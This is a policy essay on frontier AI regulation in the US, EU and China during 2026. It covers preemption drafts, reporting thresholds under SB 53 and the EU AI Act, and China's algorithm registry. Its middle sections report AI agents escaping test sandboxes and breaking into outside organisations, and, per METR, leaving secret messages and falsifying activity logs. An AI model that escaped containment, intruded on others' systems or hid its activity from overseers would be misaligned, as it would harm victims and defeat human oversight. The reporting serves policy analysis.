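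Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". State attorneys general would enforce the new national standards instead of their own states' standards. The draft itself does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

The proposed national standards borrow heavily from state laws. They use SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million and its catastrophic-risk thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and they require similar public frameworks. But they are considerably stricter than SB 53. Large developers would have to hire licensed independent auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

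The draft would also establish CAISI, the federal testing centre, in law for the first time. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that CAISI would receive $100 million a year for three years. This may be the most valuable part of the draft for building the capacity to govern catastrophic risk, because CAISI has so far depended on voluntary agreements and the goodwill of each administration.

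The ceiling would therefore have been higher than any the states had yet set, but safety groups still objected. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said the draft takes the current floor and "turns it into a federal ceiling", which would keep states from dealing with new dangers as they appear. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought it offered too little to justify overriding the states. The AFL-CIO, the main US federation of trade unions, also opposed the preemption.

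Industry was more favourable. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two technology trade associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, among the draft's supporters. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, argued that one national standard would prevent "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". But the co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue.

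The three-year limit would reduce the danger of lock-in. The audits and transparency rules would expire together with the freeze, so safety groups would want Congress to act again to save the audits, and companies would want the same to keep a single national rule. A permanent law would give neither side a reason to go back to Congress. But the easiest way to renew an expiring law is to change only its date, so Congress could extend the ceiling in 2030 without reconsidering whether it was still high enough.

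Obernolte and Trahan then split their draft into separate bills. The provisions on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). It would also let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*), a power that no state law contains.

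Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, thought disclosure and outside audits could move quickly because both large developers and safety advocates supported them. Audits had been too controversial for California in 2025, so the range of acceptable measures appears to have widened within a year. This is hard to explain if modest first laws lock in weak rules, although a series of alarming incidents with AI agents had also changed people's minds.

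### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill of its own. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds the company's confirmation that the draft follows its published policy proposals. It would work in these steps:

1. Frontier developers test their models and publish the findings.
2. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department assess each developer and its models from time to time. The developer can pay them, as long as the fee does not depend on the result.
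3. An evaluator that finds an imminent risk of a listed kind tells the department within 72 hours.
4. The department can ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model.

The judge could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. These terms closely follow SB 53, as Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* notes, but SB 53 also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

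Anthropic's draft also takes the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, which SB 53 uses to define the risks a company must describe and manage, and uses them to define when the government may intervene. A high figure does limited harm in a disclosure law, since a company that plans for large disasters will probably consider smaller ones too. But Anthropic's bill would give officials no authority to stop a model that was likely to kill 40 people. It also adds the word "imminent," which raises the standard of proof further. A later law can copy a definition that was reasonable for disclosure and turn it into a limit on enforcement, which is a more specific danger than the lock-in argument usually describes.

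The draft would also make the Commerce Department the only federal agency that could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use, and the department would need a judge's approval. That would probably rule out a repeat of June 2026, when the department used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this, but the June directive had no published reasons or independent review, and a court hearing would provide both. The hearing might be slow, though, because a judge would need technical evidence about the model's abilities, and the model could do damage before the judge ruled.

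Finally, the draft would override state rules on public risk disclosure and incident reports, which are the core of all three state laws, and on outside audits, which only Illinois requires. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the company lobbied Congress against preemption in May 2025. The two positions are compatible in principle, because Anthropic has said that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", but whether its own draft is strong enough is open to dispute. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

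### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, according to the Associated Press, cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). From January they will have 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at least 259 of the 435 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

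The main effect so far is on preemption. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* calls congressional preemption of state AI laws "far less likely" now, because Democratic proposals generally set federal minimums that states can exceed. Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act to do the same. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

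The state laws have helped make this possible in a way that neither the capacity argument nor the lock-in argument describes. If Congress passes nothing, companies still have to obey the laws of California, New York and, increasingly, Illinois. Supporters of stricter rules can therefore refuse a weak federal bill without being left with no rules. Companies that want a single national standard, meanwhile, have a reason to make more concessions to get it. Chemical manufacturers accepted a stronger federal law in 2016 under similar pressure. But the same kind of standoff has kept Congress from passing a general law on data breaches for more than twenty years.

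Democrats also plan to ask companies for information directly, and House committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents and cases of misaligned behaviour to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. That deadline is shorter than the ordinary one in any of the state laws, and the request applies even if no one is hurt. For now the companies can decline, but after January the committees will be able to issue subpoenas. Like the FTC's investigation, subpoenas rely on a general power to demand information and would not need a reporting law.

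New legislation is much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will have to win over at least four Republicans. Trump can still veto bills, as he reminded reporters the morning after the election, according to The Tribune's *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses*. Democrats also disagree among themselves about whether to license AI companies, make them liable for harm or rely on technical standards. Even so, the journalist Shakeel Hashim expects a bill on frontier models to pass in the first months of 2027 and thinks Trump might sign it, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026).

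States may act sooner. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, and no federal law stops those states from copying the Illinois audits or going beyond them. Congress had not enacted the FRONTIER Act by 1 December. Any federal bill still unfinished when this Congress ends in January will have to start again in the next one, which is more likely to let states keep their own rules.

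## What the reporting laws of California and the EU have produced so far

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California's SB 53 had been in force since January, but state officials concluded that the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold. In August the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and sent its first requests for information within four weeks.

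### From a developer to the Office of Emergency Services

Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident". Three of the four kinds require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that all the conditions must hold at once, and that officials often can't tell whether they do without the information a report would contain. The developer therefore makes the first judgement, and the state may never learn of the cases the developer decides not to report.

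A developer that decides to report uses a secure portal, which is also open to the public. The portal is linked from the web page of the Office of Emergency Services' California Cybersecurity Integration Center, a unit that mainly deals with cyber threats. According to the statute as Counsel Stack reproduces it, the form requires only four things: the date, the reasons why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer can leave out the details that Arnold and Llerena say officials would want after an attack like the one in July, such as how secure the test environment was, how long the company took to notice, and whether it had seen earlier warnings.

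Large developers also use the portal to send regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The duty covers "any" assessment a company has made, so a company that made none would have nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena warn that requiring companies to report risk assessments without setting minimum standards for them encourages companies to skip the assessments or do them badly. Kolt and colleagues raised the same concern about safety tests.

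The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, according to CalMatters (2025). The office can share them with legislators and the governor, possibly after removing what companies call trade secrets.

The office has little power to act on the reports it receives. The state's Attorney General can sue a large developer for failing to publish its documents, making false statements about compliance or failing to report an incident, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The state cannot use any of these grounds to restrict a model that its developer has honestly reported as dangerous.

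### Staff, money and enforcement in California

The Office of Emergency Services is a large agency that mostly does work unrelated to SB 53. The governor's budget for 2026–27 gave it $3 billion, mostly for grants, and 1,914 positions (California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review, 2026). There appears to be no public figure for how many of those positions involve work on SB 53.

California's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, has asked for $4.3 million in one-time and ongoing funding for its new duties under the law. It expected to spend about $250,000 of this a year on consultants and planned to start hiring only after the money was approved (GovTech's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs*).

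The office has not published a count of the reports it has received, and the number could be zero. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee responsible for privacy and consumer protection, told a hearing on 10 August that when the law passed, no frontier company had met the thresholds for an incident report. She also said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. Because the threshold is so high, a lack of reports could mean that every company is complying or that none is. A separate count of the quarterly summaries would help settle this in a way that an annual count alone would not, because large developers should be sending those summaries whether or not anything goes wrong.

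The best-known allegation of a breach came from a watchdog group, which claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the wording of its own safety framework was ambiguous. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so ambiguous wording makes a violation harder to prove. Even so, the group could examine published documents, whereas nobody outside government can examine the confidential reports. Attorney General Rob Bonta later announced an investigation into the July attack, but the state does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53.

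### Choices that California still has to make

*Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer and twelve co-authors for the Carnegie Endowment, is a guide to implementing SB 53. Its title describes the law's approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. Singer and his co-authors identify several choices that will shape how California manages AI risks "for years to come", including which companies to cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be, and how to sort incident information.

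Coverage is mostly up to legislators, since the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions. The July attack raised a further question about which models to cover, because one of those involved was unreleased and more capable than anything OpenAI had made public. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the model's full hacking ability. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between companies' internal and public models to grow, and they want reporting laws to depend less on when a model is released.

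More detailed frameworks would make it easier to show that a company had broken its commitments, but they would also give companies a reason to promise less, since SB 53 lets them write their own commitments. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development as they approached certain dangers, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A minimum standard set by the state would prevent this, but would remove the flexibility that made SB 53 acceptable.

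Sorting incident reports is easy while there are few of them. If California widened its definition of an incident, the office could receive many reports, with only a few sentences to show which were urgent. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short initial notice when a full report would interfere with fixing the problem. They would reserve rapid reporting for the most severe cases and let companies cover the rest in periodic reports.

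*Trust but Verify* also makes a version of the lock-in argument, warning that governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early and leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. Singer and his co-authors think SB 53 reduces this dilemma because it generates evidence for later laws. That is a good reason to start with a reporting law, but only if the law produces reports. A threshold that excludes almost everything generates very little evidence, and it can become entrenched just as easily as a bad safety standard.

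Some of the people who helped produce the guide now have a direct interest in how the law works. Co-authors Michael Chen and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar have joined the Office of Emergency Services and Anthropic, respectively, and Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, has moved to OpenAI. All three did the work before changing jobs, and the guide acknowledges that California needs better information on serious incidents. Chen's move is also one of the few visible signs that the office has gained expertise in AI policy.

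### What the EU can demand

The AI Act places heavier duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. They must assess and reduce dangers such as chemical and biological attacks, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. They must also protect their models against intruders and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

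On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information, require access to a model for evaluation, and order a company to correct a problem, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). If a company offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding. Anthropic's four commitments to the US government after the June export controls had no such legal backing.

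The maximum fine for breaking the main duties is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for ignoring a request for information or refusing access to a model. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €200 million for withholding evidence and up to €600 million for a serious violation the evidence might reveal. Some companies could find it cheaper to refuse, although this would invite further investigation.

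The Commission also added 38 people to the AI Office, according to the Associated Press, as cited in Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. This is a substantial gain because Winter and Bullock predicted that hiring would be a slow and difficult part of building capacity. However, the number alone does not show how many of the recruits can test a frontier model.

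The office has opened new ways for other people to send it information. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three:

- Employees and contractors can report a developer anonymously and answer follow-up questions without revealing who they are.
- Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain if they suspect that its developer has broken the rules.
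- Anybody can complain about certain AI systems, but must give their name, and this route does not cover the duties on general-purpose models.

The anonymous channel is the most useful of these for catastrophic risk because an engineer can use it to describe an escape during testing that managers decided was not serious enough to report.

### The first requests for information

The Commission sent its first information requests in late August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia and covered safety, security and training methods. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* gives the same number of companies.

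According to Nemko Digital, a compliance business, the requests to more than 30 companies were about copyright and the summaries of training data that the AI Act requires, while questions about security were a separate set. If this is right, far fewer than 30 companies may have had to explain how they contain dangerous models. People worried about catastrophe wanted the Commission to use its new powers, and it also used them to help copyright holders. Consensus measures usually serve more than one group in this way, but an office with limited staff has to divide its time between copyright and catastrophic risk.

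*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. On 16 November the AI Office briefed the Act's advisory forum on recent developments in AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. Officials are evidently following the developments most relevant to catastrophic risk. But the Commission has not published the companies' answers, and it does not appear to have announced a fine, a corrective order or a compulsory evaluation of a model.

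That may be normal for the first four months. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, as happened under earlier EU laws on data protection and cybersecurity. He also thought an order to stop using a system could hurt a business more than a fine.

### Three incidents that tested the laws

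Several developers disclosed in 2026 that their agents had reached outside systems without permission. Three cases show how officials found out.

| Incident | Did California require a report? | Did the EU require a report? | How did the news come out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July | No, according to state officials, but lawyers disagree about why | Disputed | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI later said its agents were responsible |
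| Three Claude models broke into three organisations | No, according to Mission Local | Unsettled | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July |
| OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May | No, according to Mission Local | Unclear | Reuters reported it in September |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the July attack on its own. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said its agents were responsible. A duty to report would have made little difference in those first days, because OpenAI had not yet linked the attack to its own test. Reporting laws depend on companies noticing what their models do, so the laws may need to require monitoring as well.

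Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to KQED, this is because SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think KQED overstates the exclusion, because the law excludes deception only in tests designed to provoke it, and OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability. They think increased catastrophic risk is the hardest requirement to satisfy, since the attack injured nobody and caused limited financial harm.

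In July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August METR, a non-profit research organisation that tests AI models, reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. This makes the case for deception considerably stronger, but it came out more than two weeks after Snow gave his answer. The office may have had private information, and the attack may still not have met the condition about catastrophic risk. However, if the office lacked basic facts about the incident, it could not have reliably decided whether it should receive them.

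The best public evidence came from access that OpenAI gave voluntarily. Two safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked. An authority with investigative powers could have examined what the company knew in May and what it did next. That would be more useful for judging whether the same thing might happen again.

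Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them "bilaterally" of their incidents before making them public, and Financial Express describes these briefings as voluntary. In OpenAI's case, the public already knew about the attack on Hugging Face but not who was responsible. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, without naming them.

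Both companies voluntarily briefed the Commission shortly before it gained the power to fine them, which suggests that legal powers can affect behaviour before anyone uses them. The companies had good reason to begin the relationship well and may have briefed the Commission for that reason, but they may also have wanted help or expected the news to leak. If the coming powers did influence them, the AI Act indirectly led to the AI Office getting some of its information, even though the companies may not have owed a formal report.

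The German website incident is the clearest reporting failure. It happened in May, and the public learned of it from journalists about four months later. No authority is known to have received a report before then, though OpenAI may have informed someone privately. Even so, the case shows that voluntary disclosure is selective. OpenAI could hardly have avoided explaining an attack that its victim had already announced, but it could more easily leave out an incident that nobody had traced to it.

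### When is an incident serious?

The EU's reporting duty applies only if an incident causes one of the serious harms listed in the AI Act or breaches laws that protect fundamental rights. A break-in at a software company does not obviously do either.

OpenAI filed a serious incident report about the July attack anyway, according to a consultancy's blog post, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026). In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the incident was reportable but warns that future ones may not be.

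The attack could fall within the definition if it violated data protection, which EU law treats as a fundamental right. OpenAI might then have owed a report if the agents exposed personal information, so the duty to report could depend on what happened to be stored on the machines they reached. When KQED wrote about the case in July, nobody knew whether the attack had exposed any data belonging to Hugging Face's customers.

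Suppose two models escape from the same test in the same way, but one finds a database of customer records and the other finds nothing before someone stops it. The escapes are equally good evidence that the test environment was unsafe and that the models will ignore its limits. Under a definition based on harm, only the first escape might lead to a report.

Near misses like the second have happened. The day before OpenAI accepted responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face, it disclosed that another unreleased model had left its isolated environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Hennis makes a similar point in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (2026) about an OpenAI incident involving a wiki, which he says fell below the AI Act's threshold.

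One reasonable argument for a high reporting threshold is that an office that received hundreds of trivial reports could miss an important one. A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services said that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. But the current reports take so little work that companies could easily send many more. Arnold and Llerena would at least make the theft of a model and loss of control over one reportable, even if nobody is harmed, and would let agencies adjust the list of reportable incidents as they learn. They would reserve narrower definitions for duties that require more work.

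*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) identifies a different weakness in the Commission's separate draft guidance on high-risk systems, which assumes that one system causes one incident at one time. Its example is pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to one another and raised prices without any agreement between sellers. No single price change would look like an incident. The July attack involved about 700 agents, but they all belonged to one company, so responsibility was clear once OpenAI had investigated. It would have been much less clear if agents from several developers had contributed.

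The Commission has time to correct this guidance. The EU has postponed its rules on high-risk systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. In practice, this also delays the reports that Article 73 requires from providers of these systems, including those about discrimination that ethics advocates wanted. For now, the EU's active incident-reporting duty covers the most capable general-purpose models.

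### How a missed incident changed California's plans

SB 53 did not cover the July attack, which soon led to calls to strengthen it. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to require companies to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents. It defined these as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The proposal would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, although a duty to monitor does not by itself require companies to tell the state what they find.

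On 18 September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law. He told them to consider outside evaluators, a way to shut down dangerous models, and reports on "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also told them to speed up work on two laws he had recently signed, SB 813 on independent verifiers and AB 1405 on AI auditors.

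The agencies' recommendations came out two months later and went further than SB 1047 in some respects. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set minimum safety standards itself and require independent tests throughout a model's development. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

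These are only recommendations, and most need new legislation. Newsom raised the possibility of a special legislative session, but he leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will probably decide how hard to push for them.

The episode is weaker evidence for the capacity argument than it seems, because the important information came from Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside researchers, and apparently none came from the reporting system. The law did help by giving legislators a specific gap to point to. Once an official had told a public hearing that a widely reported AI attack fell below the reporting threshold, the threshold was hard to defend. Pierson's broad definition of path dependence allows for this kind of reaction.

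The Government Operations Agency could also propose changes to an existing duty instead of inventing one, and it consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts on the recommendations. But a serious incident was still necessary, as it was for drugs and pathogens, though fortunately this one injured nobody.

There is also evidence for the lock-in argument. New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident exactly, so all three laws have the same gap. Each state will have to correct it separately unless a federal law does so first.

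Senator Scott Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the July attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an AI safety advocacy group, told Mission Local that it would have let the state start on mandatory audits and measures against loss of control. A former OpenAI employee estimated that Newsom's veto of the bill had delayed state policy by about two years. Any such delay came from the veto, not from SB 53. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated".

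### Which capacity has grown

The two laws have produced different amounts of each component of state capacity.

| Component | What had demonstrably grown by the end of November 2026 | What existed only on paper or remained unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and expertise | 38 more people at the AI Office, and at least one AI policy researcher at California's Office of Emergency Services | The posts that California's Department of Justice wanted to fill |
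| Data | Companies' voluntary accounts of incidents to the Commission | Incident reports and risk summaries under SB 53, and companies' answers to the Commission |
| Procedures | The Commission's requests for information and its anonymous reporting channel, and California's portal | A tested method of sorting reports in either place |
| Legal authority | The Commission's power to demand information, which it has used | Its powers to evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, and California's proposed power to shut models down |

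The EU's AI Office has gained much more than its Californian counterpart. It can ask companies for information they have not volunteered, and it has begun to do so. California's office has to wait for a company to decide that an incident must be reported, and then receives a short statement that it has little power to follow up.

This difference matters more than the wording of either definition. A narrow reporting duty does less damage if officials can also demand information, because they can ask about an incident that they read about in the news. The Commission did this with OpenAI and Anthropic. Arnold and Llerena recommend similar investigative powers for American states, and California could add them without settling the harder questions about safety standards or shutdowns.

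But even the AI Office has not shown that it can use information to make a model safer. Its questions about the summer's incidents were still open in late November, and outsiders cannot tell whether the answers have changed how any company tests its agents. The next useful evidence would be an evaluation by the office itself, or a commitment it makes binding on a developer. In California, it would be the Office of Emergency Services' first incident report, due from 2027. If that report contains no incidents from a year in which developers' agents repeatedly broke into other organisations' systems, legislators will have a strong reason to rewrite the definition.

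## China's algorithm registry and its later uses

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has run a compulsory registry of algorithms since March 2022, and at least three later sets of rules rely on it. Officials in California and the EU, by contrast, have had less than a year to find new uses for their reporting laws.

### How the registry began

The registry came with rules on recommendation algorithms, which select what people see in news feeds, search results and online shops. In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) traces these rules to the Communist Party's worry about online content. Toutiao, a popular news app, used an algorithm to pick stories, which made it harder for the party to choose what people read.

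Officials added other concerns as they drafted the rules. In 2020 a magazine described how delivery companies' algorithms set such tight deadlines that riders ran red lights. The public was furious, and officials added an article protecting workers. The competition authority probably asked for the ban on monopolistic uses of algorithms. The final rules resembled a consensus measure because they served censors, workers, shoppers and competition officials.

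Registration was already familiar to the Chinese government, which kept records of published books and the colour of each car. The CAC had also set up a registry for blockchain services in 2019. One expert the CAC consulted pointed to New York City's directory of algorithms used by city agencies, though China's registry covers private companies.

Under the text in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), a company must file if its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning roughly that it could sway opinion or move people to act. Filing works as follows:

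1. Within ten working days of starting the service, the company submits its name, the type of algorithm, how and where it uses the algorithm, a self-assessment, and the text it proposes to publish.
2. If the documents are complete, the regulator accepts the filing within 30 working days, issues a number and publishes the entry.
3. The company displays the number on its website or app, and reports any change within ten working days.

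A company that fails to file and refuses to correct the failure risks a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or about $1,500 to $15,000. The fine is trivial for a large platform, but regulators can also suspend updates to its service.

The public sees very little of each filing. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, examined the first 30 entries, which the CAC released in August 2022. Most were a single page with six short answers. The entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social network, contained a description that almost anyone could have guessed. The algorithm adds up how much people search for, discuss and share a topic, then multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient".

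The regulator receives more information. Sheehan and Du found screenshots in the registry's user manual showing that it asks companies to name every dataset they used for training and its source, and to say whether the algorithm processes biometric or other personal data. Companies also upload a confidential security self-assessment. They do not appear to hand over their code, contrary to some early reports. Officials may not have understood the algorithms well at first. At one meeting, staff from ByteDance, which owns Toutiao, had to explain theirs to the CAC in metaphors.

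### Three later sets of rules

Each later set of rules requires companies to use the 2022 filing system. The table lists this filing separately from the assessments companies must also complete.

| Rules on | In force from | Use of the registry | Separate assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Created it | Security assessment under other state rules |
| Synthetic media | January 2023 | Same filing, with a new procedure for technology suppliers | Security assessment |
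| Generative AI | August 2023 | Same filing | Security assessment and, in practice, official tests before release |
| Human-like AI services | July 2026 | Same filing, which officials check every year | Safety assessment at launch, after major changes and above certain user numbers |

The second set covers "deep synthesis", the use of AI to create or alter text, images, sound and video. It requires filings from companies that supply the technology to others as well as from those that serve the public. Baidu therefore filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its consumer app and once for its business customers.

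OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after officials signed those rules. The CAC and other agencies wrote new rules for generative AI within eight months, but Article 17 repeats the existing duties to file and to carry out a security assessment.

The 2026 rules cover AI companions and other services that imitate a person and offer continuing emotional interaction, and they rely on the registry. Article 26 requires providers to file under the 2022 rules and regulators to check the filings annually, according to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation of the full text. App stores must also verify that a service has completed its filing and its assessment, and can refuse to list it if it hasn't, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The 2022 rules had no such check. Being kept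 out of app stores costs a provider far more than $15,000, so the registry is now much easier to enforce for these services.

### Filing and approval

Companies make the original filing after launching a service, and the 2022 rules list incomplete documents as the only reason for refusing it. But by 2024, some companies could not release a chatbot until officials had tested it. Accounts differ on whether the registry had become a licensing system. Sheehan writes that regulators began treating it like one in 2023, withholding acceptance until they thought a model was safe enough. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who observed that many companies only had to register their security assessments and did not need a licence.

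For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024 and found two parallel procedures. The lawyers described the original filing as largely a formality. The newer one, which they call large model registration, applies to generative AI products for the public. A company submits documents, including its list of blocked keywords and its test questions, and gives officials accounts to try the model. If the officials dislike the results, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes for several rounds.

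The CAC had approved 190 models by August 2024. It does not publish failures, and no failure is final, because a company can keep trying. In May 2024 the news outlet 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models, of which about 45% had registered. Officials had not necessarily blocked the rest, since 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have wanted to release them.

The two procedures explain much of the disagreement, since Zhang's description fits the original filing and Sheehan's fits the newer one. They also complicate the story that a modest registry grew into something stronger. The strict procedure developed alongside the registry, and officials had fallen back on a 2018 assessment for new internet technologies, which predated the registry by four years. For that reason, some lawyers at first called the procedure "security assessment 2.0".

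The 2026 rules keep this separation. Providers of human-like services send a safety assessment to the provincial regulator when they launch, and again if they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Regulators can also order an assessment at any time and inspect a company that has skipped one. These powers give regulators much more control than the filing does.

### Sheehan's argument

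In his Carnegie papers, Sheehan makes a version of the capacity argument based on what Chinese officials have done. In December 2022, before China had any rules written for generative AI, he and Du wrote that officials previously "didn't know what they didn't know". They argued that even a sketchy list of important algorithms would show the CAC what information it lacked and give it a basis for asking for more. They compared this to China's early attempts to control the internet, which outsiders mocked as futile until regulators learned enough to make them work.

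By 2024 Sheehan was calling the registry a "flexible, multipurpose tool of AI governance". He cites its reuse in later rules, the new procedure for technology suppliers, and officials' withholding of acceptance in 2023. He also cites an October 2023 draft standard that set thresholds a generative model would have to meet before registering. Each training dataset would have to contain less than 4% objectionable content, and more than 90% of the model's answers to sensitive prompts would have to be acceptable.

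The prediction has held up well. China's generative AI rules came only 17 months after its first filing rules and were prompted by a popular new product. The American laws on drugs and pathogens grew more slowly, and only after people had died. Because a filing system already existed, Chinese officials could extend it in a single article and spend their time on harder questions.

There is less evidence that running the registry taught regulators anything. Nobody has shown that the 2022 filings helped the CAC write or enforce the later rules. The agency depended heavily on academics, think tanks and companies for drafting, and a single regulation could involve more than a hundred outside experts. Lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had contracted out model tests and was struggling with the number of filings, so it was considering limiting the full procedure to high-risk models. Controlling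 online speech was also a long-standing party priority, so the CAC would probably have started testing chatbots in 2023 even without the registry.

### Has China used the registry against catastrophic risk?

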